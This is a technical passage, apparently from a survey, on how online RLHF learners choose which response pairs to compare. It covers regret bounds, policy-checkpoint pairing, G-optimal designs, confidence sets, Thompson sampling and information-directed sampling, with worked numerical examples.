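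The regret proof relies on the same match between the bonus and the pairs. Write ℓ(R) for the log-likelihood of a reward function, R_t for the reward function behind π_t, and Δ_t for its error, R_t − R⋆. Because R_t maximises the likelihood plus the bonus,

J(π⋆) − J(π_t) ≤ [ℓ(R_t) − ℓ(R⋆)]/α + E[Δ_t(b) − Δ_t(a)], with a from π_{t−1} and b from π_t.

The first term is small because R_t can fit the labels better than the true reward only by fitting noise. The second is the error in the reward difference on the same kind of pair that the learner compares in round t, so if the policy is bad in that round, the pair is likely to expose the error. In VPO, a would instead come from the calibration policy, which the learner does not sample from.

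### The regret bound and its exponent

Li and Yan analyse only multi-armed bandits, with a single prompt and A responses whose rewards are unrelated. Regret grows like T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where β = 1/η is the weight of the KL penalty. Without a penalty, β is 0 and regret grows like √T. The exponent is 0.505 at η = 50, 0.545 at η = 5 and 0.667 at η = 1.

The exponent comes from pairs in which one response is much better than the other. Let g be the difference in their rewards, and let ρ be the probability of the worse response under π0 divided by that of the better one. Ignoring constants, two things limit the loss from such a pair:

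- Each label carries information of order e^(−g), and a strong bonus can pull the fit away from the labels. The learner may therefore need about αe^g comparisons to judge the pair correctly.
- A Gibbs policy with roughly correct rewards produces the worse response only ρe^(−ηg) times as often as the better one. In T rounds, the learner therefore makes at most about Tρe^(−ηg) such comparisons.

As g grows, the first number rises and the second falls. They are equal when e^g = (Tρ/α)^(1/(1+η)), so the pair adds at most about α(Tρ/α)^(1/(1+η)) to the regret, however large the reward range is. The analysis avoids a factor exponential in the reward range because the least informative pairs are also the rarest. A smaller α lowers this bound but increases the loss from fitting noise, which totals about T/α. Setting the two equal gives regret of order T^((1+η)/(1+2η)), which is the same exponent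 written in terms of η.

The ratio ρ could still be huge, so the full bound needs an assumption about π0. Whenever one response's reward exceeds another's by at least log τ, π0 must give the better response at least 1/κ times the probability of the worse one. The regret is then of order

(τ + κ^β T^((β+1)/(β+2))) × a polynomial in A, r_max and log T.

In the running example no two rewards differ by more than 1, so the assumption holds with κ = 1 for any τ above e, even though π0 is 90 times as likely to produce the worst response as the best. κ matters for wider reward ranges, but its effect is mild when the penalty is weak. If κ is e^150, a plausible value for long texts, κ^β is about 20 at η = 50 and about 10¹³ at η = 5. If the second response is sampled from π0 instead, Li and Yan's lower bound implies regret at least proportional to κ when the reward range is wide enough.

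The polynomial factor is the main obstacle to using this bound for language models. Without a KL penalty and with r_max = 1, the bound is of order A²√T for large A. With a thousand possible responses, it falls below T only after about a trillion rounds, even ignoring constants and logarithms. A language model has far more possible responses, and the analysis provides no way to generalise from one response to another. Li and Yan leave open the extension to multiple prompts.

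They also leave open whether the exponent is the best possible, and conjecture that any method without exponential factors must have a slower rate in T. There are reasons to doubt the conjecture. As η approaches 0, the exponent approaches 1, even though the problem becomes easier because π⋆ approaches π0. And when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regret of Wang and colleagues' optimistic comparison method is logarithmic in T and only linear in η. The conjecture could still be true for wide reward ranges, where small label errors can correspond to large reward errors.

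### An earlier argument for pairing new and old policies

Wu and Sun (2023) had already compared the current policy with the previous round's policy in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*. Their learner takes a sequence of actions in each round, and the labeller compares two whole sequences. To explore, the learner adds random noise to its reward and value estimates, then adopts the policy that is best under the noisy estimates.

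They give two reasons for the pairing. The first is that two draws from a policy become more alike as it becomes more deterministic, so comparing them yields less information. In the running example, two draws from π⋆ coincide 35% of the time at η = 5 and almost always at η = 50. The second reason is that the previous policy does not depend on the noise added in the current round. The proof requires this independence to show that the noisy estimates are optimistic often enough.

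Drawing the second response from an old policy would not help much if the policy barely changed between rounds. The noise in Wu and Sun's algorithm and the bonus in Li and Yan's make successive policies differ. A purely greedy learner that paired successive policies would behave almost like one that draws both responses from the current policy, and could get stuck in the same way.

Pairing each new policy with the previous one also helps when users see both responses. Each policy appears once as the new one and once as the old one, so the total regret is about twice that of the new policies alone. Wu and Sun define regret to include both responses and use this argument to bound it. Li and Yan's bound counts only the regret of π_t, so including both responses would about double it. If π0 were the second policy instead, its responses would add regret that grows linearly in T.

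Wu and Sun also reduce the number of labels. The learner asks for a label only if two reward models drawn from its current distribution are expected to disagree about the pair being compared by more than a threshold. With a threshold of T^(−s), for s up to 1/2, regret grows like T^(1−s) and the number of labels like T^(2s). No algorithm can achieve a better tradeoff in T. Ignoring other factors, a million rounds with s = 1/4 would give regret of about 32,000 and use about 1,000 labels. With s = 1/2, regret falls to about 1,000, but the learner may need a label in every round.

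This calculation ignores large factors. For d features, one term in the regret bound is of order d^8.5, or about 300 million when d = 10. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the bounds also contain powers of e^H, where H is the largest possible total reward, so pairing new and old policies doesn't by itself remove the exponential factor.

### Raising the opponent in intervals

SE-POPO, which Chen and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, removes that factor. It is the interval method from the discussion of two-stage sampling. It uses each newly learned policy as the next fixed opponent.

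The opponent's quality affects how many comparisons it takes to tell two responses apart. Suppose the responses have rewards 9 and 10. Against an opponent with reward 0, they win 99.988% and 99.995% of the time, and it takes about 28,000 comparisons per response for the standard error of the difference in win rates to shrink to the size of the difference itself. Against an opponent with reward 9, they win 50% and 73% of the time, and about 8 comparisons per response are enough.

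The learner doesn't have a good opponent at the start, so Chen and colleagues first change what it tries to maximise. Within an interval, the learner measures success by how often its responses beat those of the fixed sampler. Its bonus is the predicted winning rate against that sampler, not the predicted reward. Over T rounds, the total shortfall in winning rate, compared with the policy that has the highest expected reward, is at most of order

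√(dT log(T/d) log(|R|/δ)) + βT·KL(π_max ‖ π0),

where π_max is that highest-reward policy, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and β is again the KL weight. Neither term contains e^(R_max), because the learner measures its errors in probabilities throughout and never converts them into rewards. The weight β must shrink faster than 1/√T, which keeps the second term small as long as the divergence is moderate. If π_max always gives one response, the divergence is only the logarithm of that response's inverse probability under π0, or 4.6 for the third response in the running example.

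A high winning rate guarantees some progress even against a weak opponent. Suppose the best response to a prompt has a reward 10 units higher than the sampler's response, so it wins almost always. If the learner's winning rate is within 25 percentage points of the best response's, the learner wins at least about 75% of the time, and its reward is at least ln 3 ≈ 1.1 higher than the sampler's. When the learner's policy becomes the next sampler, the best response's lead shrinks to at most about 8.9. Later gains are smaller, but about R_max intervals are enough.

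In the last interval, the learner can convert winning rates into rewards without an exponential factor. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response is at most one unit better than the sampler's, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R_max times its shortfall in winning rate. The exponential factor applies only to responses far better than the sampler's, and no such responses exist when the sampler is good.

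The theorem assumes a linear preference model in addition to Bradley–Terry, which is a strong condition, but Chen and colleagues extend the result beyond linear models using a more general complexity measure. Their theorem also defines each new sampler as a uniform mixture of all the policies from the preceding interval, so an exact implementation would have to store all of those policies.

The bonus also adds computation, because its gradient requires fresh responses from the policy during training. Chen and colleagues therefore propose a version that uses only the sampler's responses and lowers their probability under the new policy, much as Li and Yan's bonus does. The two versions differ by at most β/2 times the KL divergence between π0 and the policy that is best under the candidate reward when the penalty is ignored. Since β is small in this theory, the guarantee is essentially the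 same.

### A distribution designed for estimation

Earlier policies give the learner better responses to compare against, but they may all undersample the same response. A designed distribution avoids this by covering every direction in which the reward could vary. The idea comes from experimental statistics, where a G-optimal design allocates measurements to minimize the largest prediction variance.

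Take the version of the running example in which the learner knows that rewards are proportional to φ = (0, 0.5, 1) but not their scale. The learner draws both responses in each pair independently from one distribution μ. For a response a, the squared error in its predicted reward relative to the average is proportional to

(φ(a) − mean of φ)² / variance of φ,

where the mean and variance are under μ. The table gives the largest value over the three responses.

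| Sampling distribution | Variance of φ | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy (0.9, 0.09, 0.01) | 0.029 | 30.3 |
| Uniform | 0.167 | 1.5 |
| Half first, half third | 0.25 | 1 |

The best design never samples the second response, because comparing the two extremes is the fastest way to estimate the scale. It draws half its data from the worst response, since designs are chosen for accurate estimates, regardless of the quality of the responses sampled. If each response has its own feature, the best design is uniform and the largest value is 2, compared with 99 under π0. These optimal values follow from a 1960 theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz, which states that the smallest attainable maximum equals the number of dimensions in which the features vary. For linear rewards, the maximum is the centred version of the coverage coefficient D², so a G-optimal design is the sampler with the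 smallest D².

With many prompts, the design must also decide how often to use each prompt. Kim and colleagues construct what they call a preferential G-optimal design in three steps:

1. For each prompt x, they compute the best distribution over responses, as in the example. This gives a maximum of d, the number of features.
2. They subtract from each feature vector φ(x,a) its mean under that distribution, and compute a second G-optimal design over all combinations of prompt and response.
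3. They keep only the prompt frequencies from the second design, and use the distributions from step 1 to draw responses.

The resulting maximum error over all prompts and responses is at most d². Let V be the covariance of the centred features under the final design, averaged over prompts, and let M be their second-moment matrix under the design in step 2. Step 1 ensures that M is at most d times V in every direction. Step 2 ensures that the error measured with M is at most d for every prompt and response, so the error measured with V is at most d × d. Kim and colleagues leave open whether a better choice of prompt frequencies could reduce d² to order d.

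### The half-and-half sampler

The learner uses this design in two rounds. In each round, it draws n pairs from an equal mixture of the current policy and the design, obtains labels as usual, and fits a new policy to that batch by DPO. The current policy is π0 in the first round, and in the second it is the policy fitted in the first round. Prompts come from their natural distribution in the policy half and from the design in the other half.

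As in their theorem on repeated batches, Kim and colleagues assume policies proportional to π0 exp(θ·φ), with θ⋆ of norm at most B. The guarantee requires

n of order dB²/ε²,

up to logarithms, for an error of ε after the second round. Here ε is the standard deviation under π⋆ of the error in θ·φ, so the KL-regularised gap is about ε²/(2η). The sample size contains neither the coverage of π⋆ by π0 nor the factor 1/λ from the theorem on repeated on-policy batches.

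The proof follows the same logic as two-stage sampling. The design half of the first batch makes the estimate accurate enough on every response for the fitted policy to cover π⋆. The policy half of the second batch then makes the error small on the responses that are likely under π⋆. The half-and-half sampler needs only two rounds, and its design is ready before any labels arrive, whereas the earlier hybrid method of Xiong and colleagues needs about d rounds and a new exploration policy after each one.

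The theorem also requires the KL weight 1/η to be of order 1/B, which keeps the range of rewards bounded, and ε to be at most of order 1/d. The condition on ε raises the number of pairs needed. After n pairs, the average squared error under the design is of order dB²/n, and the worst error is up to d² times larger. The fitted policy is a reliable sampler only if this worst error is below a constant, which requires n to be of order d³B². With ten features and B = 8, that is 64,000 pairs. With 4,096 features and B = 5, it is about 1.7 trillion. The half-and-half sampler therefore replaces a dependence on coverage with a steep dependence on the number of features, which is worthwhile only when there are few features or π0 is very skewed.

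The condition on rewards matters because the design doesn't account for the flat ends of the logistic curve. Suppose the rewards in the one-feature example are 0, 5 and 10. The design still compares the first response with the third, although the third now wins almost every time. Comparing the second with the third would give about 37 times as much information about the scale, even though their features are only half as far apart.

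The design is also hard to compute when the responses are generated by a language model. Standard convex optimisation methods such as Frank–Wolfe repeatedly find the response with the largest predicted error and move some probability to it. They reach an approximate solution in time roughly proportional to d, but each step has to search the whole set of responses, and with 50,000 possible tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. The construction also needs a separate design for every prompt, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether special structure in the features could avoid this.

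A developer could instead generate a few dozen candidate responses to each prompt and compute the design on those. The guarantee would then cover only differences that appear among the candidates, so the method would again depend on the model that generated them. The theorem also assumes that the features stay fixed, but features taken from the last hidden layer of a language model would change during training.

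### Several reference models

If one reference policy rarely produces good responses, another may produce them more often. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, replace the single KL penalty with a weighted sum of penalties, one for each of K reference models π₁, …, π_K, with weights w_i that sum to 1. The optimal policy is again a Gibbs policy, but its reference is the normalised geometric mean

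π_G(a|x) = Π π_i(a|x)^(w_i) / F(x),

where F(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula is exact because the weighted sum of KL divergences equals the single divergence from π_G minus log F, and F does not depend on the policy. Every result for one reference policy therefore applies with π_G in its place. In particular, the suboptimality gap from offline data still falls like C/n, where C is now the coverage coefficient of π_G.

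That coefficient is at most the weighted geometric mean of the models' own coefficients, and it can be much smaller. Suppose the running example has a second reference model with probabilities (0.01, 0.09, 0.9), the mirror image of the first. Each model alone has a coefficient of 100. With equal weights, their geometric mean is about (0.34, 0.32, 0.34), which has a coefficient of 3.1.

The geometric mean can also make the coefficient worse, because one model is enough to make a response rare. Suppose the second model gives the third response a probability of one in a million and the other two about 0.1 and 0.9. The geometric mean then has a coefficient of about 5,800, compared with 100 for the first model. If either model gives a response zero probability, the geometric mean does too, and samples from it will never include that response.

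An ordinary average of the models is safer for collecting data, and its coefficient in this second case is 200. Aminian and colleagues show that the average takes the place of the reference policy when the penalty uses forward KL, and that it covers every response that any of the models can produce. Under the usual penalty, a learner can still anchor its objective to the geometric mean while sampling from the average, because the two roles are separate. The average gives every response at least F times its probability under the geometric mean, so coverage worsens by a factor of at most 1/F. The average is also much easier to sample from, since the learner only has to pick a model at random and sample a response from it. Exact sampling from the geometric mean requires normalising over all complete responses.

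### Requirements and fallbacks

| Second distribution | What the learner needs | Fixed fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Previous policy | One stored checkpoint and an exploration bonus or noise | None |
| Policy from the last interval | Stored checkpoints and an exploration bonus | Only within an interval |
| G-optimal design | Fixed features for all prompts and responses | Yes |
| Average of reference models | The models themselves | Yes |

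Earlier policies are the easiest choice for a language model, since training produces checkpoints anyway. They also provide opponents of similar quality, which matters most when the reward range is wide. But if the current and previous policies both give a good response little probability, only the bonus or noise can raise that probability. The guarantees assume that the learner optimises the bonus exactly, which is hard to ensure for a neural network.

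A design or an average of reference models keeps producing neglected responses however the fitted policy changes, but neither improves as the learner does. Drawing some second responses from one of these and the rest from recent policies would keep some of both advantages. In the running example, after an unlucky first label, the third response appears in about one in 7,000 pairs if the learner draws both responses from recent policies and has no working bonus. Drawing a tenth of the second responses from π0 raises this to about one in 900.

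## Which actions count as plausibly good

An estimation design and a fixed π0 both keep sampling the worst response, no matter how well the learner already knows its reward. The learner can use fewer labels and reduce regret by comparing only responses that could still be the best. To do this, it needs a way to turn labels into a list of candidates without excluding the best response.

### From a confidence set to a list of candidates

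Let ℓ(R) be the log-likelihood of all labels so far under the reward function R. The learner keeps every reward function that fits nearly as well as the best one:

S = {R : ℓ(R) ≥ max ℓ − ζ}.

This is a confidence set. The plausible set for a prompt contains every response that some R in S ranks highest.

The threshold ζ controls the probability that S excludes the true function R⋆. If the labels come from R⋆, the likelihood ratio exp(ℓ(R) − ℓ(R⋆)) has an expected value of 1 for any fixed R, so the probability that it ever exceeds N/δ is at most δ/N. With N candidate functions, setting ζ = log(N/δ) keeps R⋆ in S throughout all rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. While R⋆ is in S, the best response is in the plausible set.

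With a hundred candidates and δ = 0.05, ζ is about 7.6. Suppose that in the running example the learner compares all three pairs equally often, and the labels arrive in their expected proportions. After 45 comparisons of each pair, the interval for the third response's lead over the first excludes zero, so the learner excludes the first response. The third response's lead over the second could still be between about −0.5 and 1.5, so both remain. Excluding the second takes 174 comparisons of each pair, because halving the true lead roughly quadruples the number of labels needed.

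Comparing all three pairs to the end would take 522 labels. A learner that drops the first response as soon as it can, and then compares only the other two, needs 321. Regret falls by a larger proportion, from 261 to 114, when measured in ordinary reward and averaged over the two responses shown.

Dropping responses works when the goal is to find the single best one. Under the KL-regularised objective with η = 5, however, the optimal policy π⋆ gives even the worst response a probability of 26%. A policy that never produced that response but otherwise matched π⋆ would score 0.06 lower on this objective, so the learner should rule out policies instead of responses.

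### A main policy and an exploring policy

Xiong and colleagues split the work between two policies. The main policy π¹ is the Gibbs policy of the maximum-likelihood reward, with no bonus. The exploring policy π², which they call the enhancer, supplies the other half of each pair. For any policy π, let U(π) be the largest error that the data allow in the estimated difference in expected reward between π and π¹. The plausible policies are those with

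(1/η) KL(π ‖ π¹) ≤ U(π),

averaged over prompts, and the exploring policy is the one among them with the largest U. The left side is what π would lose compared with π¹ if the current estimate were exactly right. A policy is therefore plausible only if the uncertainty about it is large enough to make up for that loss.

The optimal policy π⋆ always passes this test while the confidence bounds hold. Under the true reward, π⋆ is at least as good as π¹, and switching to the estimated reward changes the difference between them by at most U(π⋆). Under the estimated reward, π⋆ is worse than π¹ by exactly (1/η) KL(π⋆ ‖ π¹), so this quantity is at most U(π⋆).

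Suppose the learner in the running example knows the first two rewards accurately but estimates the third at 0.3, with a margin of error of 0.7. The main policy gives the third response a probability of 2.2%, and the exploring policy raises this to about 88%. When one response is drawn from each policy, 87% of pairs compare the third response with another one, versus 4% when both are drawn from the main policy. If the margin of error were only 0.1, the exploring policy would give the third response a probability of only about 5%. If the third response is in fact worth 0.3, the exploring policy loses about 0.6 per draw with the wide margin and 0.003 with the narrow one.

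The guarantee assumes rewards that are linear in d features, with parameters of norm at most B. In each round the learner collects m pairs, where

m is of order d/(γ²ε²) and γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)).

After T rounds, where T is about d log T, at least one main policy has a gap of order ε. The total number of labels is of order d²/(γ²ε²), up to logarithms. The learner uses a validation set to pick the best main policy.

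The proof first bounds the main policy's gap by U(π⋆), and hence by U(π²), because π⋆ is plausible and π² maximises U. So when the gap is large, the pairs being compared are uncertain and their labels are informative. With d features, the learner can encounter large uncertainty only about d log T times, so the uncertainty must be small in some round.

The method doesn't require π0 to cover good responses, but it can need many response pairs. Ignoring constant factors, it takes about 36 rounds of 26,000 pairs with ten features, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, and about 44,000 rounds with 4,096 features. The factor 1/γ² grows from about 26 at B = 1 to about 22,600 at B = 5. The analysis also doesn't use the flatness of J near its maximum, so its rate is 1/ε², compared with η/ε for two-stage sampling.

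The constraint on the exploring policy matters most when users see both responses. Xiong and colleagues show that π² is worse than π¹ by at most 2U(π²), a bound that shrinks as the learner becomes more certain. In a version with one pair per round, the combined regret of the two policies grows like (d/γ)√T. Their simpler variant uses π0 as the second policy, but it relies on an existing dataset that covers the difference between π⋆ and π0.

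### The same scheme for general preferences

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) extends the scheme to preferences that may contain cycles. The main policy is the equilibrium of the two-player game under the fitted preference function. The paper measures this policy's loss against its strongest opponent, so the learner needs to learn how the policy does against opponents it hasn't yet played. The exploring policy is the opponent against which the main policy's predicted result is most uncertain, considering only preference functions that fit past data well enough.

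Let D be the eluder dimension of the preference functions over T rounds. If T is at least 2D and each round has

m = 18T log(2TN/δ)/ε²

pairs, then with probability at least 1 − δ some main policy is within ε of the equilibrium value. For D = 10, a hundred candidate functions, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, that is 20 rounds of about 406,000 pairs.

In this basic version, the exploring policy can be any policy, and nothing limits how bad its responses are. Ye and colleagues therefore add a second version that restricts it to policies whose KL divergence from the main policy, divided by η, is no larger than the uncertainty about them. The restricted set always contains the main policy's strongest opponent, so the learner can still discover the main policy's weaknesses. The exploring policy now has its own guarantee, though it is weaker than the main policy's. When the main policy is within ε of equilibrium,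 the exploring policy is within order √ε. The batches must also grow with the fourth power of the largest |log(π/π0)| over all policies.

### Confining the reward model instead

Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, uses a confidence set for caution. The method, PbPO, keeps the set S of reward functions that fit the labels nearly as well as the best one. In round k it chooses

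π_k = argmax over π of min over R in S of {E[R(x,a)] − E[R(x,b)]}, with a from π and b from π_{k−1}.

The new policy has to improve on the old one even under the least favourable reward function that the data allow. Keeping the old policy gives an improvement of zero, so the best choice is never worse than that. If R⋆ is in S, each policy is therefore at least as good as the one before. In the running example, a learner whose policy always gives the second response would switch to the third only once every function in S ranked the third higher.

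A cautious learner could stay with a mediocre policy forever, so PbPO needs a separate source of exploration. In each pair, one response comes from the previous policy and the other from an exploring policy, chosen from the whole class to maximise the uncertainty of the comparison. If π⋆ is much better than π_{k−1} but the learner fails to switch, S must still contain functions that disagree about these two policies. The exploring policy then finds a comparison at least as uncertain as the one between them.

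For linear rewards, the regret over K rounds is of order κd√K, up to logarithmic factors, where κ is the largest value of 1/σ′ over the possible reward differences. No algorithm can do better than order d√K. If the reward is a sum over H tokens, the upper and lower bounds are κdH^(3/2)√K and dH√K. Jia calls these rates nearly optimal, which is fair for their dependence on d and K. However, κ grows exponentially with the range of the reward, which can be very wide when the reward is a sum over many tokens.

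The regret also counts only π_k. The exploring policy has no plausibility constraint, so PbPO may keep showing users responses already known to be poor, as long as their exact rewards are uncertain.

### No label when only one candidate remains

The list of candidates can also tell the learner when to stop asking. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, propose an algorithm called AURORA, which in each round

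1. finds all preference functions whose predictions for past labelled pairs are close to those the learner made at the time, with a total squared difference of at most Λ;
2. lists the response that each of these functions ranks highest for the current prompt;
3. if the list contains one response, uses it for both halves of the pair and requests no label;
4. otherwise draws both responses from the list and requests a label.

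The preference functions must be transitive, so that each one has a highest-ranked response. The prompts can arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. In step 4 the learner draws uniformly until its possible regret reaches about √T and then favours responses with smaller estimated shortfalls.

Let A be the number of responses, d the eluder dimension, and Δ the smallest lead that the best response has over any other, across all prompts. Up to logarithms, AURORA guarantees

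regret of order min(√(ATΛ), A²Λ²d/Δ) and labels of order min(T, A³Λ³d²/Δ²).

The regret includes both responses, and the learner doesn't need to know Δ. Since Λ hardly grows with T, both quantities almost stop growing when Δ is large.

The lead Δ appears because, when the list has two entries, two functions must differ by at least Δ on a new comparison. One fits the past data but ranks a wrong response above the best one, while the true function gives the best response a lead of at least Δ. The eluder dimension limits how often this can happen. When the list has a single entry, that entry is the best response, so the round adds no regret.

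Sekhari and colleagues also show that the dependence on Δ is unavoidable in general. For any algorithm whose regret never exceeds order √(AT), there is a problem with Δ = √(A/T) on which it needs a number of labels proportional to T. With three responses and a million rounds, this Δ is about 0.0017.

The bounds are much too loose to predict how many labels a learner will use. With Bradley–Terry labels, a hundred candidate functions and δ = 0.05, Λ is nearly 4,000. In the running example, where Δ = 0.5, the second term of the label bound exceeds six trillion even with d = 1, but the elimination rule above finished after 321 labels.

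Near-ties are a more basic problem, because a language model can often answer a prompt in two almost equally good ways, which makes Δ close to zero. Sekhari and colleagues extend the theorem to this case by counting the rounds T_ε in which the lead is at most ε. The label bound then gains a term proportional to T_ε², so a thousand near-ties in a million rounds are enough to remove any guaranteed saving. A practical rule would have to stop requesting labels when the remaining candidates are almost equally good, even if the learner can't tell which is best. Wu and Sun's disagreement threshold does something similar.

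### Two draws from the posterior

A confidence set needs a threshold, and it treats a response that barely passes the same as the favourite. Thompson sampling avoids both problems. The learner starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it with each label. In each round it draws one reward function from the posterior and plays that function's best response, so its probability of playing a response equals the posterior probability that the response is best. The learner gradually plays poor responses less often, without explicitly eliminating them.

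*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) makes two independent draws because a comparison needs two responses. Its learner acts over several steps in an environment with S states and A actions per state. Each draw includes a guess at the rewards and at how the environment responds, and the learner computes the best policy for that guess. It then runs both policies and receives a preference between the two resulting sequences of states and actions.

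Both sequences count towards regret, but the label depends only on the difference between them. In a one-step problem, the learner learns nothing if both draws lead to the same response. This happens in 46% of rounds when the three responses in the running example have posterior probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. In a problem with several steps, a policy paired with itself can still produce two different sequences because the environment is random.

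Drawing the same response twice is harmless if that response is the best one, since neither draw adds regret. As the posterior concentrates on the right answer, informative pairs and pairs that add regret both become rare. Repeats are harmful when the posterior concentrates on a wrong answer. If it gives the second response a probability of 98% and the third 2%, both draws are the second response in 96% of rounds. In those rounds, each draw adds 0.5 to the regret, and the label provides no information.

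Novoseller and colleagues prove that the learner eventually recovers. A response that it neglects keeps a wide posterior, so sooner or later a draw gives it a high reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chance that each draw selects the optimal policy tends to 1, and the Bayesian regret over T steps approaches a rate of

S√(2AT log A).

This result is asymptotic, so it doesn't limit how long a confidently wrong phase can last. It also assumes that the probability of winning is a linear function of the reward difference, not a logistic one. Standard analyses of linear bandits assume that every action that adds regret also gives the learner information about that action's reward, so the proof instead bounds the ratio of squared regret to information gained.

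In three simulated tasks, the method clearly outperforms an earlier preference-based algorithm and comes close to a learner that sees numerical rewards. In one of the tasks, RiverSwim, an inferior strategy is easy to find, and most versions of the method do best with slightly noisy labels rather than the cleanest ones. According to the paper, this is because nearly noiseless preferences make it harder to escape the inferior strategy.

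### Approximations for language models

None of these rules carries over exactly to a language model. Listing the plausible responses would require maximising every reward function in S over all possible texts, and there is no formula for U for neural networks. Sekhari and colleagues leave a practical version of AURORA to future work. PbPO replaces its hard constraint with a penalty. The reward model minimises the new policy's advantage over the old one minus a multiple of the log-likelihood, while the policy maximises that advantage. The weight on the log-likelihood replaces ζ but, unlike ζ, does not correspond to a confidence level.

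For the exploring policy, Xiong and colleagues suggest variants of the main policy. The developers of Claude compared responses from checkpoints at different stages of training, and those of Llama 2 also varied the sampling temperature. Another option is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the main policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Ye and colleagues use it with n = 4, choosing the winner by tournament because general preferences provide no scores. The KL divergence of the best-of-n policy from the main policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.64 for n = 4.

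Best-of-n sampling thus stays near the main policy, as the constraint requires, but it doesn't select for uncertainty. The table again uses the learner that estimates the third reward at 0.3 with a margin of error of 0.7.

| Exploring policy | Probability of the third response |
|---|---|
| Same as the main policy | 2.2% |
| Best of four | 0.8% |
| Main policy at temperature 2 | 9.6% |
| Most uncertain plausible policy | 88% |

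Best-of-four makes the underrated response even rarer, because it selects responses using the same estimate that underrates it. A higher temperature makes that response more likely, but it does the same for all rare responses, including those already known to be poor.

An ensemble of reward models comes closer to the theory. Xiong and colleagues describe training five models independently and subtracting the variance of their scores from the mean, which makes the learner cautious. For exploration, the learner could instead pick the candidate on which the models disagree most. This works only if the models disagree about unfamiliar responses and the candidates include the neglected response. In the example, four draws from the main policy include the third response 8.5% of the time, and a hundred draws include it 89% of the time.

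## Setting the mixing weights from regret and information gain

A plausible set limits which responses the learner compares, but not how often it compares them. A fixed mixing share sets that frequency in advance and keeps it the same as the learner improves. Information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2014, resets the frequency each round by weighing the learner's expected regret against its expected information gain.

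### Regret per unit of information

Let r_t(π) be the expected regret in round t if the learner draws its action from the distribution π, and let I_t(π) be the expected information gain about which action is best. Both are averages over the learner's current beliefs. The information ratio is

Ψ_t(π) = r_t(π)² / I_t(π),

and the learner samples from the distribution with the smallest ratio. An action that teaches the learner nothing has an infinite ratio on its own unless its expected regret is zero, so the learner can't settle on such an action while it still has doubts.

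The regret bound takes only a few lines. By definition, r_t = √(Ψ_t I_t) in every round. If the ratio never exceeds M, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E[Regret(T)] ≤ √(M·T·E[Σ I_t]).

Regret in a round can be large only if the expected information gain in that round is also large. The total information gain is at most H, the entropy of the learner's initial beliefs about the best action, because entropy can't fall below zero. Expected regret is therefore at most √(MHT).

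Russo and Van Roy bound M for rewards that the learner observes directly and that vary by at most 1. M is at most K/2 for K actions with unrelated rewards and d/2 for rewards linear in d features. If each observation reveals the reward of every action, M is at most 1/2. These bounds come from an earlier analysis of Thompson sampling. They also hold for information-directed sampling, which minimises the ratio and so never has a larger one than Thompson sampling. For three equally likely candidates and a million rounds, the regret bound is about 1,300.

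The two methods can behave very differently. In one of their examples, exactly one of K actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. An extra action gives 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the best action, so trying it once identifies the best action. Because the extra action is never the best, neither Thompson sampling nor a rule that picks the action with the highest plausible reward ever tries it. Both test the ordinary actions one at a time, with regret proportional to K. Information-directed sampling tries the extra action first, and its regret does not grow with K. A rule that compares only plausibly optimal responses would never select a response that is informative but known to be suboptimal.

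The method also does well on ordinary problems. In a simulation with ten unrelated actions, yes-or-no rewards and 1,000 rounds, its average regret was 18.0, compared with 28.1 for Thompson sampling and 22.8 for the best upper-confidence-bound rule tested.

### Mixing the greedy duel with one alternative

The smallest ratio is always attainable by mixing at most two actions, as Russo and Van Roy prove. For comparisons, the action is a pair, and one natural choice is the greedy duel, in which both responses are the learner's current favourite. Let δ be its plausible regret. It provides no information, because the two responses are the same. Suppose an alternative pair has regret δ + g and information gain I. If the learner picks the alternative with probability p, the ratio is

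Ψ(p) = (δ + pg)² / (pI).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2gp = δ + pg, so p = δ/g. If δ is larger than g, the ratio falls all the way to p = 1. The best probability is therefore

p = min(1, δ/g),

and when δ is at most g, the ratio is 4δg/I.

With δ = 0.1 and g = 0.4, the learner explores in a quarter of the rounds. The ratio is 0.16/I, compared with 0.25/I for exploring in every round. At the optimum, exploration adds pg = δ to the expected regret, the same amount as the greedy duel.

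The formula for p does not include the information gain I, which matters only when the learner chooses between alternatives. If δ is at most g for every alternative, the best one has the smallest extra regret per unit of information, g/I. The learner's behaviour therefore doesn't change if the estimates of I are wrong by the same factor for every pair.

In the running example, suppose the learner knows that the first two responses have rewards 0 and 0.5, and believes that the third has reward 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. Regret here is in ordinary reward, averaged over the pair. For q below one half, the favourite is the second response, and the greedy duel has expected regret q/2. Comparing the second with the third always has regret 0.25. The rule then makes this comparison with probability 2q/(1 − 2q), or 1 if q is at least a quarter. That is two thirds of rounds at q = 0.2 and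 4.2% at q = 0.02. Two independent Thompson draws would differ in 32% of rounds at q = 0.2 and 3.9% at q = 0.02. So when the learner is confidently wrong about the third response, information-directed sampling corrects the mistake almost no faster than Thompson sampling.

The learner has to randomise in problems like this. Russo and Van Roy consider an action known to pay 1/2 on average and an unknown one that pays either 3/4 or 1/4. Any rule that always makes the same choice from the same beliefs has linear regret for some initial beliefs. For example, if the unknown action has a 10% chance of being the better one, the knowledge gradient rule never tries it, because no single observation could change which action the learner thinks is best, and so the rule loses an average of 0.025 per round forever. The formula above, with δ = 0.025 and g = 0.2, gives the unknown action a probability of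 12.5%.

### A dueling algorithm with confidence bounds

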